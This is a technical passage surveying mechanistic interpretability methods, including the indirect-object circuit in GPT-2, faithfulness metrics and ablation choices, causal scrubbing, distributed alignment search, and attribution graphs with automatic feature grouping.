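Wang and colleagues made the best-known attempt to sort a network's components into named groups. They looked for the attention heads, among the 144 in GPT-2 small, that complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They called this task indirect object identification. A simple algorithm solves it by listing the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

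"Interpretability in the Wild: a Circuit for Indirect Object Identification in GPT-2 small" measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's score minus the other name's score before the network converts scores to probabilities. The average difference was 3.56, and GPT-2 scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. The paper used path patching to work backwards from the output, found 26 attention heads, and sorted them into seven classes.

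| Class | Job in the example sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
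| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Attend to names in the same way but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for these jobs varies. For the name movers, the researchers simulated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the five top-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Changing the position of the repeated name in the signal from the duplicate token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but not their positions had less than 8%. The duplicate token and induction heads therefore pass on a pointer to where the first "John" is, not the name itself.

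When the researchers ablated all three name movers, they were surprised to find that the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup heads, took over. They picked out the eight with the most influence after the ablation. Before the ablation, four of these had already behaved much like name movers, while the other four had attended to names in different ways. The class is defined by what its members do after the ablation, so its label doesn't describe a single function in the intact network.

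#### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. They used mean ablation, with averages taken over sentences that had three different names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the fact that a name is repeated, which is part of what the circuit has to work out. If F(X) is the average logit difference when only X is intact, the criteria are:

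- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit should do about as well as the whole network.
- Completeness: for every subset K of the circuit, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small, so removing the same heads from both should have the same effect.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a subset K such that removing v after K makes a large difference.

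The tests use subsets to account for redundancy. A circuit that contains only one of two copies of a mechanism fails the completeness test when K is that copy. If the circuit contains both copies, removing a head from one may change nothing until the other copy is also removed. Arora and colleagues' completeness score covers only the case where K is the whole circuit.

The 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full logit difference, for a faithfulness of 87%. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit was weakest on completeness. It did well when K was a random subset or one of the named classes, but when the researchers built K one head at a time to maximize the mismatch, the mismatch reached 3.09, nearly the size of the whole effect. These subsets usually included heads from more than one named class, so the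 classes don't capture all the ways the heads depend on one another.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full one, so measuring faithfulness could not have shown that those heads were missing. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads did show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. The researchers left every MLP block in place throughout. GPT-2 can't do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first are removed, so the 26 heads don't fully explain how the model does it.

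The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the story raised how often GPT-2 favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, while adding a sentence about John did not raise it. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

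#### What later work changed

Later tests refined some of the groups and cast doubt on the scores. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether the four S-inhibition heads could be divided further. The best assignment of whole heads had three carrying the position of the repeated name and the fourth carrying its identity. Subspaces within the heads separated the two signals better, so even a single head was too coarse a unit.

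*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits. One circuit, for completing Python documentation, passed the test of minimality. Removing 20% of the connections from two others had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

The figure of 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at particular token positions. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the same circuit and varied the test. When they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads, which fits the original hypothesis better, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit scored the correct name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full network did. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower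 when they ablated at every token position instead of particular ones. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name higher.

Even the order of averaging and dividing affects a circuit's score. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 10 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 8 and 0.3. Dividing the averages gives 82%, but averaging the two percentages gives 190%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found a large spread between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even if the circuit behaves quite unlike the network on many prompts.

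Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to show why no single ablation is correct. For each position in a text, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. This connection seems unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the position information unchanged, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys it. Earlier researchers had searched for the circuit with resampling but compared the results with the correct circuit for zero ablation, which made three search methods look flawed. When Miller and colleagues used the same type of ablation for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

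In their words, "The ablation partly determines the task." For the sentence about Mary and John, zero ablation tests for a circuit that predicts that a name should come next and also chooses which name. With mean ablation, it is already given that a name comes next, so the test covers only the choice between names.

Newer circuits are also sensitive to the choice of ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing documentation that were found by resampling from altered prompts. Under mean ablation, the accuracy of two of them, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, fell to zero, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92%. The problem seems to grow with the share of connections ablated, and isolating a smaller circuit means ablating more of them. But the choice doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies models that learn from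 examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a set of heads completely removed the extra one under zero ablation, mean ablation and a version tailored to each prompt.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. They treated a circuit as more faithful if its output distribution was closer to the full model's, measured by KL divergence, and as better if it more often gave the full model's answer on new prompts under resampling (or, on a task about comparing years, a correct answer). They counted how often the less faithful circuit was the better one.

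Among altered versions of the indirect-object circuit, Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness picked the worse circuit in 6.1% of pairs with resampling, 24.7% with mean ablation and 19.5% with zero ablation. On the task about years, it picked the worse circuit in 53.4% of pairs with zero ablation. The comparison favours resampling, because resampling also decides which circuit counts as better. But even when resampling was used for both, faithfulness picked the worse circuit in 13.2–24.4% of pairs produced by four automatic search methods. Some of these disagreements arise because a circuit's output distribution can move closer to the model's while its top answer changes. Geng and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the altered inputs that the remaining components receive during the test. Restoring some of the original signals reversed 96 of 100 persistent errors that they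 had selected. A small difference in faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that one grouping is better than another.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing uses the hypothesis to determine which activations to replace. The researcher states the hypothesis as a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a map from the simpler graph's nodes to nodes of the first graph. The method then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true.

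Redwood Research describes a network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D computes whether at least one check succeeded. The third number and component C are assumed to be irrelevant. When the network processes (5, 6, 7), the test may give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both cases. It may also give D its activation on (8, 0, 4), because at least one check succeeds on both inputs. It may give C its activation on any input.

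A component with a counterpart in the interpretation may take its activation from any input on which the counterpart has the same value, while other components may take theirs from any input at all. The algorithm works backwards from the output, choosing at random among the permitted inputs at each step. For instance, it computes D's activation from new activations of A and B, each computed from other inputs that agree on the relevant check. A single output may therefore depend on pieces of many different inputs.

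The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered:

loss recovered = 100% × (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_model)

L_model is the network's normal loss, L_scrubbed is its loss after the replacements, and L_random is the loss when its outputs are shuffled among the inputs. If these are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, the hypothesis recovers 75% of the loss. This percentage is useful for comparing hypotheses about the same behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much of the computation a hypothesis explains, and because it is an average, it can hide errors that cancel out.

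Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. One hypothesis was that two heads in different layers both test whether there are as many opening as closing brackets and whether the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third head checks that no bracket closes before it has opened. Causal scrubbing tests this grouping more thoroughly than removing the three heads would, because it also checks which differences between inputs the heads ignore.

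A vague hypothesis permits fewer replacements, so it can score well without explaining much. Redwood Research also accepts that causal scrubbing cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. The test checks whether inputs that the interpretation treats as equivalent are interchangeable in the network, but it doesn't check how activations encode values. A full test also takes a lot of computation because it treats each path from input to output separately, and as Miller and colleagues note, the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation instead, partly because even one of the conditions of causal scrubbing proved much harder to satisfy.

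### Distributed alignment search

The methods so far test groups of ready-made components. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a group among directions in activation space. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduce it with a network much like the earlier one whose two neurons store two binary inputs in rotated form. This network should answer "true" only when both inputs, x₁ and x₂, are 1. Its neurons compute

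h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "true" when h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ stores the first input. If so, replacing h₁ on the base input (0, 1) with its value on the source input (1, 1) should change the first input to 1 and make the answer "true". On the base input, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Replacing h₁ with the source value, 0.60, raises the sum to only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If the researcher instead reverses the rotation, replaces the first value, and then reapplies the rotation, h₁ becomes 0.60 and h₂ becomes 1.28, so the answer is "true".

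In a large model, the researcher replaces the activation vector h_base with

h_new = h_base + R(Rᵀh_source − Rᵀh_base)

R is a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Rᵀh gives the k coordinates of the vector h along these columns. The formula subtracts the base's coordinates from the source's and adds the difference to the base vector along the same directions. The part of the base vector perpendicular to these directions stays the same.

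DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and trains R to make the outputs after swaps match the high-level model's predictions as closely as possible. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, preferably on pairs of inputs not used in training. In the original method, the researcher chose k by trial and error, but Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace along with R.

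Geiger and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on two tasks. In a small network trained on the pair-matching task described earlier, DAS found separate subspaces for whether each pair matched, and these could not be split into representations of the individual objects. In the other task, a language model judged whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Every swap of the subspace succeeded, but the subspace held the identities of the two words side by side, like a group of neurons that holds a and b but not their sum.

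### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used DAS to find a functional unit made of neurons. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "what month is six months after August?" The model added six to eight (August is the eighth month) to get 14, then converted 14 to February. It did this even though it represents months and weekdays in a circle, and so might have found the answer by moving around the circle.

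The researchers trained DAS separately on each task and found the same location each time. Just before the MLP block of layer 18, at the last token, they could swap either the starting month, day or hour or the number to be added with over 95% accuracy. After that block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, which suggests that the block combined the two numbers.

Swaps between tasks gave stronger evidence. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question about months into a sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. For questions about months that the model got wrong, the copied subspace still produced the correct sum 63% of the time, so in those cases the mistake arose when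 the model converted the sum to a month.

To find the neurons responsible, they measured how much of each layer 18 neuron's output vector lay within the subspace that DAS had found for the answer. In ordinary addition, 28 neurons passed the threshold of 0.4, about 0.2% of the layer's MLP neurons. For months, 16 neurons passed, for weekdays 15 and for hours 26, and all but one of these were among the 28.

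| Change to the MLP block of layer 18 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| none | 95% |
| set the 28 neurons to zero | 24% |
| set all the other neurons to zero | 86% |

The 28 neurons are therefore important to the task and nearly sufficient for it within this block. The rest of the network remained intact, so the last row does not show that 28 neurons can add by themselves. Most of the errors in that row came from sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think their threshold missed some neurons that help with those sums.

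Each neuron in the group responds periodically as the sum increases, and the neurons fall into separate clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with a period of 10 responds similarly to sums of 4, 14 and 24. For 18 + 4, the clusters together indicate that the sum is even and that it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, 10 or 20. Two neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Setting just these two to zero made the model more likely to give neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as expected from their proposed role.

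This is better evidence for a functional unit than a single ablation score, because the label predicts what happens in different tasks and when different parts of the group are missing. But it comes from one model and covers only addition. Moving the periodic signals directly changed the answer only at ten times their normal strength, so other signals probably contribute. The researchers have not explained how later layers convert the sum to a month.

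### What the benchmarks found

Researchers could choose whichever of the many possible tests favoured their own method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues uses fixed tasks, prompt pairs and scoring methods, and keeps part of the test data private. It covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and has two tracks.

The first track is about locating circuits. Each method submits circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections upwards. Faithfulness is defined as in Arora and colleagues' formula, with activations from paired prompts in place of averages. If f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit with a share k of the connections, the two scores are

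CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. It can exceed 1, because a circuit may leave out components that make the right answer less likely, like the negative name movers. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit is from matching the network, so its ideal value is 0.

Attribution patching of connections with integrated gradients did best on average. On the indirect-object task, its CMD was between 0.01 and 0.04 in all four models, while random circuits scored about 0.7. On harder science questions in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.22. Circuits made of whole components did much worse, because including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections. Exact patching was not reliably better than estimates that need less compute. For Qwen-2.5 on the indirect-object task, it scored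 0.49 and the best estimate scored 0.01. One reason may be that exact patching measures each connection's effect separately, which doesn't always predict the effect of removing many together. Mueller and colleagues also had to run it on fewer examples.

The second track covers locating variables, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The table lists interchange intervention accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

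| Method | Position of the correct option | Country of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% | 58% | 54% |
| Selected coordinates of the activation vector | 66% | 53% | 47% |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58% | 50% | 38% |
| Whole activation vector | 46% | 47% | 35% |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the high-level model, whereas the other methods can only select from what they are given. More surprisingly, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector. The benchmark calls these coordinates neurons, but most of the vectors come from the residual stream, so the comparison provides little evidence about the MLP neurons discussed earlier. The low scores for the carried 1 may mean that the model doesn't use that variable. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama tracks sums by their remainders,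 which is consistent with this explanation.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises a public competition that followed. One team raised the best CPR for GPT-2 on the indirect-object task from 2.30 to 2.43 by combining the estimates of several methods. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data. This gave very low CMD scores on several tasks, but the score for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions was much worse than the baseline's. No method was best on both CPR and CMD.

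Gains were larger for variables. Adding a nonlinear step to DAS during training raised average accuracy on one variable, a city's country, from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, so they want further checks before anyone treats such gains as discoveries about the model.

Both tracks measure how well a method finds a group or a variable, not whether a researcher has described a circuit's parts correctly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces what it calls the first benchmark for such descriptions, in which AI agents must explain what a circuit's components do and how they work together.

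## Grouping features in the causal graph of a single prompt

The tests described so far need a hypothesis about which components work together. Researchers without one can trace a single answer back through the network to the components that produced it. The result is an attribution graph, which maps the components active on one prompt and estimates how much each contributed to the next. It usually has far too many nodes to read, so researchers merge nodes that appear to play the same role into supernodes. They originally did this by hand. Several methods now do it automatically, but they use different criteria for what counts as the same role.

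### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version of the method that later work builds on. They first train a cross-layer transcoder. Like other transcoders, it imitates the network's MLP blocks with features that are mostly inactive, but each of its features can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later layer. For layer i,

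fᵢ = JumpReLU(Eᵢxᵢ)

m̂ᵢ = D₁ᵢf₁ + D₂ᵢf₂ + … + Dᵢᵢfᵢ

Here xᵢ is the residual stream at that layer, and fᵢ lists the activations of the layer's features. The matrix Eᵢ determines what the features respond to, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The matrix Dⱼᵢ turns the features of layer j into a contribution to layer i, and m̂ᵢ is the resulting estimate of the MLP output. The training loss penalises errors in this estimate and active features.

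Substituting these estimates for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident. Small errors grow as they pass from layer to layer.

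To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They measure the difference between each estimate and the real MLP output on that prompt, then add it back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how strongly each head attends to each token, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The local replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It may still respond differently when a researcher changes something, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

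The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each token position, the likely next tokens, and error nodes, which represent the constants. Thanks to the freezing, a feature's input before the threshold is a simple sum of the edges leading into it:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 6 units of input from a "Dallas" feature, 1 from a "state" feature and 2 from an error node. Its total input is 9, and two-thirds of that comes from "Dallas". The 2 units from the error node remain unexplained, because no edges lead into an error node.

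Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. Each entry in the resulting matrix A is the share of one node's input that comes from another. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the strength of that path, and adding up paths of every length gives the total influence of each node on every other:

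B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If "Dallas" supplies half of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to the answer, this path adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the influence of "Dallas" on the answer. The researchers keep just enough of the most influential nodes to account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

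Two scores measure how much of the computation the graph still explains. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that doesn't come from errors, with influential nodes counting for more. Replacement is the share of the influence on the answer that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to errors. Both scores treat pruned nodes as errors. On one prompt about an acronym, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

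Some computations don't appear in these graphs, so grouping features can't recover them. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" if the text has already mentioned an Aunt Sally. The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show how the model came to attend to that word, because attention is frozen. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when the answer depends on their being suppressed.

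### Merging nodes into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and many look like near-duplicates. Ameisen and colleagues had their 18-layer model complete the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding most strongly to different capitalisation and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered on this prompt, and all three features promoted the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them into one supernode.

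Large transcoders learn very specific features, which is one reason for the near-duplicates that grouping recombines. The researchers collected 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also tended to be narrower in larger transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues grouped features that were active in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens or had similar edges, depending on what they wanted to claim about the mechanism. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Some members also had unrelated meanings. One feature in the "Michael Jordan" group was more active on the word "synergy" than on his name. The researchers also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

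Once the groups are fixed, a formula gives the edges between them. For each node n in the target group T, let e(n) be the share of its input that comes from outside T, and let A(n, S) be the share that comes from the source group S. The edge is a weighted average over the members of T:

edge from S to T = Σ e(n)·A(n, S) / Σ e(n)

Suppose T has two members. One gets 80% of its input from outside the group, including 40% from S. The other gets 20% from outside, including 10% from S, and the rest from the first member. The edge from S to T has a weight of (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.34, while a plain average would be 0.25. The weighting gives less importance to members that mainly pass on input from other members.

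A cross-layer transcoder already does some grouping during training. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapsed the chain into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it doesn't show "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, as the longer one did. If this reinforcement also happens in the original network, the shorter graph omits part of the mechanism.

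### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Its introductory example, which the study of Llama's neurons later replicated, is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", which it might reach by first identifying the state as Texas or by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

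The researchers sorted the features by hand into groups much like those later found in Llama. Features in a "say" group, such as "say Austin", promote a particular kind of output, while those in the "capital" group represent the concept of a capital. In the merged graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". Direct edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin" features, so the model appears to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

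Lindsey and colleagues chose the groups and labels, then tested them by suppressing one group at a time, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

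The best evidence came from swapping one group for another. The researchers replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt and found a matching "California" group. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" one, and the model answered "Sacramento". This resembles an interchange intervention, except that the researchers chose how strongly to activate the new group. Some replacements that were not US states had to be activated more strongly.

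Part of the agreement between the graph and the tests is automatic, because suppressing "Dallas" with attention frozen is almost bound to weaken the features it feeds directly. The effects further along, especially on the answer, are the informative ones. Ameisen and colleagues describe their validation as very coarse, because they usually changed a whole group at once and reported the layer at which the change had the largest effect. In a broader check on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the graph's estimates, finding a correlation of 0.72. The predictions were reasonably good for a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

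Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes. When the method worked, a trained reader could spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. At that rate, reading 1,000 graphs would take one person roughly six months to a year of full-time work.

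### ADAG: grouping by causes and effects

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole process, from tracing the graph to labelling the groups. They traced graphs of MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the method from their earlier study of neuron circuits.

They argue that researchers usually take too narrow a view when they label a component, because they look only at the text where it is most active and the next tokens it directly promotes. In a sample of neurons, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain activation only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions further along in the text. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was active at an earlier position.

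ADAG therefore computes two lists of numbers for each neuron on each prompt. The input attribution estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation. The output contribution estimates how much the neuron adds to the score of each likely next token. If xᵢ is the vector for token i, n is the neuron's activation and zⱼ is the score of candidate j, then

input attribution for token i = xᵢ · ∂n/∂xᵢ

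output contribution for candidate j = n × ∂zⱼ/∂n

Two neurons count as similar only if both lists match. For each prompt, ADAG computes the cosine similarity p between their input attributions and the cosine similarity q between their output contributions. It replaces negative values with zero and takes the harmonic mean:

s = 2pq / (p + q)

The score s is high only if p and q are both high. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is 0.18. If two neurons respond to the same tokens but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, q is negative and s is 0. ADAG then averages s over the prompts on which both neurons appear in the graph.

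The next step is spectral clustering, which looks for groups of neurons with high similarity inside each group and low similarity between groups. If S is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total similarity, the algorithm computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

It then uses the eigenvectors of L with the k smallest eigenvalues as coordinates for the neurons. Neurons that share many strong links end up close together, and the standard k-means algorithm divides the neurons into k groups. The researchers set k by hand and used 64 for a dataset of questions about capitals.

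When ADAG formed 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had opposite effects on every candidate answer. When the researchers ran k-means directly on the lists, 10.3% of these pairs did, and the groups were much more uneven in size. But many of the boundaries between ADAG's groups are unclear. Its silhouette score, which measures how much closer neurons are to their own group than to the nearest other group, was only 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1.

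Language models write one description of each group's inputs and another of its outputs. A description's score is the correlation between the group's real attributions or contributions and those a language model predicts from the description. In a test on eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas prompt, the language models' input descriptions averaged 0.77 and an expert's averaged 0.78. For outputs, the language models averaged 0.81 and the expert averaged 0.65. The comparison is biased towards the language models because their descriptions were the best of 20 attempts, selected using the same score.

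On the Dallas prompt, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting a single group to zero usually had little effect on the top answers, but a few groups had a larger effect.

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| "capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

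These results fit the labels. Without the group for capitals, the model names the state instead of its capital, and without "Dallas Texas" it is less certain which state the question is about. ("Oklahoma" is also the first word of Oklahoma City, the state's capital.) The third group normally suppresses southern capitals.

However, the "Dallas Texas" group combines the city and the state, which the manual analysis had separated into two steps. This may be due to how ADAG defines similarity. Its input attribution goes all the way back to the prompt, so neurons for Texas and for Dallas can both trace back to the word "Dallas".

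A second experiment used prompts that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice. Scaling the activations of a single group could sharply raise or lower the share of harmful answers.

### Grouping by written descriptions

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach. They gave GPT-5 mini descriptions of transcoder features from Gemma-2-2B and asked it to sort the features.

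GPT-5 mini first describes each feature, based on five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or drops groups. Its instructions are to separate "say X" features from features for X itself, to keep features that suppress X apart from both, and to leave most grammar and punctuation features ungrouped.

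The researchers tested the method on 100 two-step questions about capitals. The intermediate step was a US state in half of them and a country other than the US in the rest. The method produced a group for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant features were in the graph but GPT-5 mini didn't group them. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such features.

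The figure of 97 warrants caution because GPT-5 mini receives the prompt along with the descriptions. It can work out by itself that Dallas is in Texas, so it might create a "Texas" group whether or not Gemma uses one. The researchers did check the groups by intervening on them. Suppressing a group generally lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activations raised it, even on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

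Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs, using two tests. In the feature test, a language model receives a description of a group and has to pick which one of ten described features belongs to it. In the text test, it has to pick which five of ten texts activate the group's features.

| Grouping | Features per group | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
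| Human | 4.9 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 4.0 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 26.4 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

GPT-5 mini has an advantage on the feature test because it formed its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the test uses. On the text test, the two are about equal. The wrong options may also be easier to rule out when GPT-5 mini has sorted the whole graph, because they come from the ungrouped features, which are then mainly those it left out as irrelevant to the prompt.

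The strongest argument for the method is its low cost. Annotating a graph costs about 5 cents if it has 40–80 features and about 60 cents if it has about 585, whereas a researcher would need one to two hours. This makes it practical to search for interesting graphs without knowing in advance which ones they are. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia, which would cost around $50 at 5 cents each. They had another language model rate the graphs, read ten selected from its ratings, and found two worth reporting. In one of these, Gemma continued a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". River features were active, although the sentence doesn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may already have been predicting the river's name.

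The method ignores the graph's edges and each feature's layer and token position. On arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier studies had found.

### Probe prompting: grouping by response

A feature's activation on a single prompt can have several explanations. Probe prompting tries to tell them apart by measuring the feature's activation on new prompts. The 2025 post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* introduced the method on two questions about capitals, where it did better than geometric clustering on measures of interpretability. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) tested it on a larger scale using features from a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2-2B.

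A language model identifies the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five new prompts about them. For the Dallas prompt, these include "The capital city of Texas is Austin". The method records where each feature is most active in each new prompt, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role.

| Role | Response to the new prompts |
|---|---|
| Dictionary | Most active on the same content word in at least 80% of them |
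| Concept | Most active on several related content words |
| Relationship | Active across much of the prompt, without a sharp peak |
| Say X | Most active on small words such as "is" or "the" just before X |

Features with the same role and the same name form a group. The rules classify one feature in the Dallas graph as "Say (capital)" because, in the new prompts, it was active on "the" and "as", and most strongly just before the word "capital". The original prompt alone might suggest that it detects the word "is", where it was most active. Each assignment comes from a numerical threshold, so a researcher can check and change it. However, the researchers adjusted the thresholds on pilot examples and did not measure how much the groups depend on the threshold values.

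On the Dallas prompt, the method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, with a completeness of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human version with 21 features in five groups scored 0.70 and 0.30. These scores don't measure the quality of the grouping, because they depend only on which features were grouped, not on which group each feature was put in. Shuffling the 458 features among the eight groups would leave both scores the same.

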